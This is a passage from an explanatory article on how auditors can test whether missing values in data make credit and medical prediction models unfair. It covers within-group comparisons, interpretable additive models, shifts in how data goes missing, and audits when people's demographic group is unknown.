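Deleting values can produce records unlike any in the training data, so the auditor should delete values together if they would normally be missing together, such as two laboratory results from the same blood sample. People who disclosed a value may also differ from those who didn't, so the penalty measured in the first group may not apply to the second. A fifth test is needed to find the reason for the penalty, because this one measures only its size.

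### Test 5: hold the group fixed

An auditor can test whether a missing value signals risk or group membership by comparing, within each group, the outcomes of people who have the value with those of similar people who don't. This requires the outcomes, the mask (the record of which values are missing), each person's group and the model's other inputs.

In the random version of the loan example, the default rate within each group is the same for applicants with and without a blank. In the debt-related version, the rate for applicants with a blank is 6.7 points higher in group A and 6.4 points higher in group B, so most of the 5.9-point penalty reflects risk.

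With 1,000 records, though, the test is weak. Even in the random version, the 95% confidence interval for the within-group difference, pooled across both groups, would extend about 5 points either side of the estimate, so finding no difference would not rule out a real difference several times larger than the 1.4-point penalty. An auditor should report the interval, not just whether the difference was significant. The test also can't correct for subgroups that nobody recorded or for outcomes that depend on the gap.

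Whether the model passes depends on the rule the lender chose. In the debt-related version, the accuracy rule allows the full 5.9 points, the within-group rule allows 5.4, and the consent rule allows none.

### Reading the effect of a gap from the model

With some models, an auditor can see the effect of a gap directly. A generalised additive model computes its score as a sum with one term for each field:

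score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f depends on only one field, so a developer can draw it as a curve. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses a modern version of this model, the explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from many small trees. If the developer codes a blank as a number that can't be a real measurement, such as −5 for the blood test bilirubin, the curve has a separate step for "missing", and the height of that step is what the blank adds to the score.

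A nonzero step shows only that the gap helps predict the outcome once the other fields are in the model, though the researchers treat it as evidence that the gaps are not MCAR. A step of zero doesn't prove that the gaps are random.

The curves also reveal coding mistakes. In a dataset on deaths from pneumonia, heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, probably because it was normal, and the missing values were coded as zero. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125. The model gave the zeros the lowest risk on the curve (−0.04) but added 0.22 to the score throughout the empty range. It would have overestimated the risk for any future patient with a normal heart rate on record. According to Chen and colleagues, previous users of the data had not noticed the problem.

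Filling gaps with an average causes a different error. The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and values near 1,000 are healthy. In one intensive care dataset, the ratio was missing for 60% of patients, mostly because doctors assumed it was normal. The missing values had been replaced by the average, about 323, and the model's risk curve drops sharply at that number. Patients whose ratio really is 323 have impaired lungs, but the model gives them the same low risk as the healthy patients who were never tested.

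More elaborate methods of filling in missing values made this harder to see. When Chen and colleagues estimated the missing ratios from similar patients or with a random forest, the filled values were still too low but spread over a wide range. The sharp drop disappeared, and the model underestimated risk for many more patients with poor lung function.

Most complex models have no such curves, so developers explain them with software that divides each prediction among the fields. If the software receives only the filled record, it will attribute an untested patient's low risk to a P/F ratio of 323. A doctor would take this as a finding about the patient's lungs, although nobody had measured them. The auditor should therefore keep the original mask with the explanations, and compare people whose value was real with people who have the same value only because someone filled it in. Elaborate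 filling leaves no single suspicious number to look for, so without the mask the auditor may find nothing.

McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, avoid filling altogether. Their model, M-GAM, has a separate term for each reason a value is missing:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ βⱼₘ × 1(field j is missing for reason m) + adjustments

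When one field is missing, the adjustments change the curves of the others. For 23 fields, each with one reason for being missing, this makes 552 possible inputs, which is too many to read, so training penalises every non-zero weight. On FICO's home-equity data, a version with 20 non-zero weights was more accurate than several much larger models. McTavish and colleagues interpret the code −7 as "no information of that type", a third reading of this disputed code. But since each code has its own term, a lender can see whether −7 raises or lowers the score, whatever the code means.

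A visible term can still be a proxy. In both versions of the loan example, the curve would show a higher score for a blank, and only test 5 would show whether that was because blanks track group membership or because they track risk.

### When the gaps change

A model can pass every test and fail later because people start leaving different fields blank. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, call this missingness shift, in which the process that produces the gaps changes while people and their outcomes stay the same.

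One US healthcare provider's records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while official figures put the share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy, and had not told the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise quickly without any change in patients' health.

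Zhou and colleagues prove that the effect of the change depends largely on whether the model has the mask. If gaps are random or depend only on fields that are complete for everyone, the best prediction for a given set of recorded values and a given mask stays the same after the change, although some masks become more common. A sufficiently flexible model that has learned these predictions can continue to use them.

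Without the mask, a missing value looks like an ordinary zero, and the best predictor changes when the rate of missing data changes. Zhou and colleagues show that an old linear model can then do worse than always guessing the average. Suppose the outcome is 3X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and X₂ is −3X₁ plus noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. The model learns the weights 3 and 1. If X₁ then goes missing for everyone and the model reads it as zero, its squared error is 10, while guessing the average would give an error of 2. With larger weights, the ratio between these errors can grow without limit. For gaps that are completely random, Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that needs only the share of non-zero values in each field before and after the change.

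The guarantee for models with a mask doesn't hold when a gap is a proxy for group. Suppose the lender in the random version of the loan example redesigns its form, and group B's gap rate falls from 50% to 10%. The 100 applicants who still leave a blank are now a representative sample of all applicants, and 8.8% of them will default. But the model still predicts that 10.2% will default, so a lender with a 10% cut-off would refuse them all. The guarantee fails because the gaps depended on group, which a group-blind model doesn't have as an input.

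Researchers disagree about whether models that use gaps are more fragile in practice. According to *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026), one could expect them to be less robust to a shift than models that assume MAR. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, argue that ignoring the gaps makes a medical model perform poorly in new settings. Their network predicts survival, as well as when the next laboratory tests will happen and which ones doctors will order. They trained it on intensive care patients admitted on weekdays and evaluated it on weekend patients, who get fewer tests if they are doing well. They report that it was more robust to this change than models that ignored the pattern of testing.

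But a weekend in the same Boston hospital is a mild change. Their theoretical argument also holds only for very small shifts, and they acknowledge that real medical settings probably differ by more. So the result gives little reason to expect that a model would still work with a new form or in another country.

Other methods try to prepare a model for gaps it hasn't encountered. *MIRRAMS* (2025) deletes additional values during training to imitate possible future masks, and reports better results than existing methods under various shifts. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) trains models to rely less on fields likely to be blank, but warns that these models can also get worse when data collection changes. An auditor can look for such weaknesses in advance by following *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), which recommends reporting accuracy separately for each kind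 of mask, including for the worst-performing group, and testing models with masks that were rare in training.

### When the auditor does not know the group

Auditors need to know people's groups for any of the five tests to show who is affected, but this information is missing for some people. Those people often have more blanks elsewhere too, as in the English emergency records, so leaving them out removes many of the records that matter most to the audit.

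Suppose the auditor in the loan example doesn't know which group 100 of the applicants belong to, and 60 of those 100 left the debt field blank. Among the other 900, the gap rates are 6.8% in group A and 43.8% in group B. If the 60 who left it blank all belong to group B and the other 40 to group A, the rates become 6.4% and 59.1%. With the opposite assignment, they become 13.8% and 35.0%. The AUC in test 2 could therefore be anything from 0.61 to 0.76. The auditor can claim that the mask is informative about group, but not that the AUC is 0.70.

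Kher and colleagues apply the same idea to police records, where officers often leave a driver's race blank. In Seattle, officers almost never recorded it. The researchers assigned drivers whose race was missing to different groups and found that estimates of racial bias can change fundamentally depending on the assignment. Because the officers who fill in these records are also the ones under scrutiny, an auditor has little reason to assume that the blanks are random.

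Outside data can narrow the range. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, and a census that links occupation to ethnicity. They work out every joint distribution that fits both sources and calculate the fairness measure for each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of results always contained the true value. The average of the range was close to the truth overall, but for the ratio of approval rates between groups, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.41. A ratio of 1 means equality, so an error of that size could hide serious discrimination or suggest it where there is none, which makes the range safer to report than the average. The experiments used only three yes-or-no variables, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a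 mask with dozens of fields would need a simpler summary.

Auditors can also guess each person's group from their name and address. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that such guesses can make bias look larger or smaller than it is. In an audit of gaps, a person with a blank address is also harder to classify.

Sometimes a patient's group is recorded, but late. Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, followed 5.3 million US primary care patients whose race was eventually on file. Race was recorded late for 73% of them, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days. Patients with a delay were older and less healthy, and had more visits. An audit of the first quarter of 2018 done as soon as the quarter ended would have had race data for only 59% of patients. It would have underestimated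 by 5.6 percentage points the share of Hispanic patients who had a common diabetes test.

Comparisons between groups were less distorted because the errors often went in the same direction, but they were still unreliable locally. In Arkansas, an early audit would have found almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, data for the same quarter showed a difference of more than five points. Guessing race from names and addresses significantly improved the comparisons for only three of six health measures. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that a provider could exploit delays to get a more favourable audit. An auditor can prevent this by deciding in advance which patients to include and repeating the analysis when more records are complete.

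Another approach is to ask people to donate the information. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, designed with a European recruitment platform that has more than 10 million candidates. The paper notes that the EU AI Act's permission to use sensitive data against bias doesn't explicitly extend to monitoring a system that is already on the market. Consent given to an employer is also legally doubtful, because applicants may fear the consequences of refusing. In the paper's design, candidates instead give the data to an independent third party, and only after learning the result of their application. The platform and the third party then use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a joint result without either side seeing the other's data.

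Data donation solves much of the legal problem but not the statistical one. He and colleagues expect low trust to produce small and biased samples. Someone who leaves fields blank on an application may well decline to donate their ethnicity too, so a donated sample could lack the people whose blanks the auditor wants to study.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes nine items that every audit should disclose, including how many people's group is unknown, whether labels are missing more often for some groups than others, and how much the result varies by chance. The last item comes from an experiment with US census data. Repeating the audit with every label present but a different random seed and sample changed which fairness method it recommended in 53.8% of comparisons, while hiding people's groups during training changed the recommendation in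 37.3%. The experiment always used the true groups for evaluation, so it doesn't show that auditors can measure group differences without knowing people's groups.

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, including the number of people whose demographic category is unknown.

### What the documentation should record

Later auditors can repeat these tests only if the developer has written down what a blank means. For the debt field in the loan example, an entry might look like this:

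| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Causes | Applicant declined; applicant did not know; old form did not ask |
| Coding | Empty cell with a separate code for each cause; never a zero, which means no debt |
| Handling | Same method in training, testing and use |
| Rule | Consent rule: a blank scores 8.8%, the rate for all applicants |
| Gap rates in training | Group A 10%, group B 50%; repeat the tests if either changes by 5 points |
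| Group unknown | 100 of 1,000 applicants |

Staff should record why a value is missing when the gap arises, because the cause is hard to reconstruct later. Chen and colleagues show how much an auditor can infer without such a record. Like the researchers in the Pennsylvania study, they trained models to predict which values were missing, but they used intensive care data. The model for sodium had an AUC of 0.99, and the best predictor was whether bilirubin was also missing. This makes medical sense, since the comprehensive blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium. Urea was missing more often in patients with a normal temperature, perhaps because doctors saw less need for a blood test. The documentation should label causes inferred this way as guesses.
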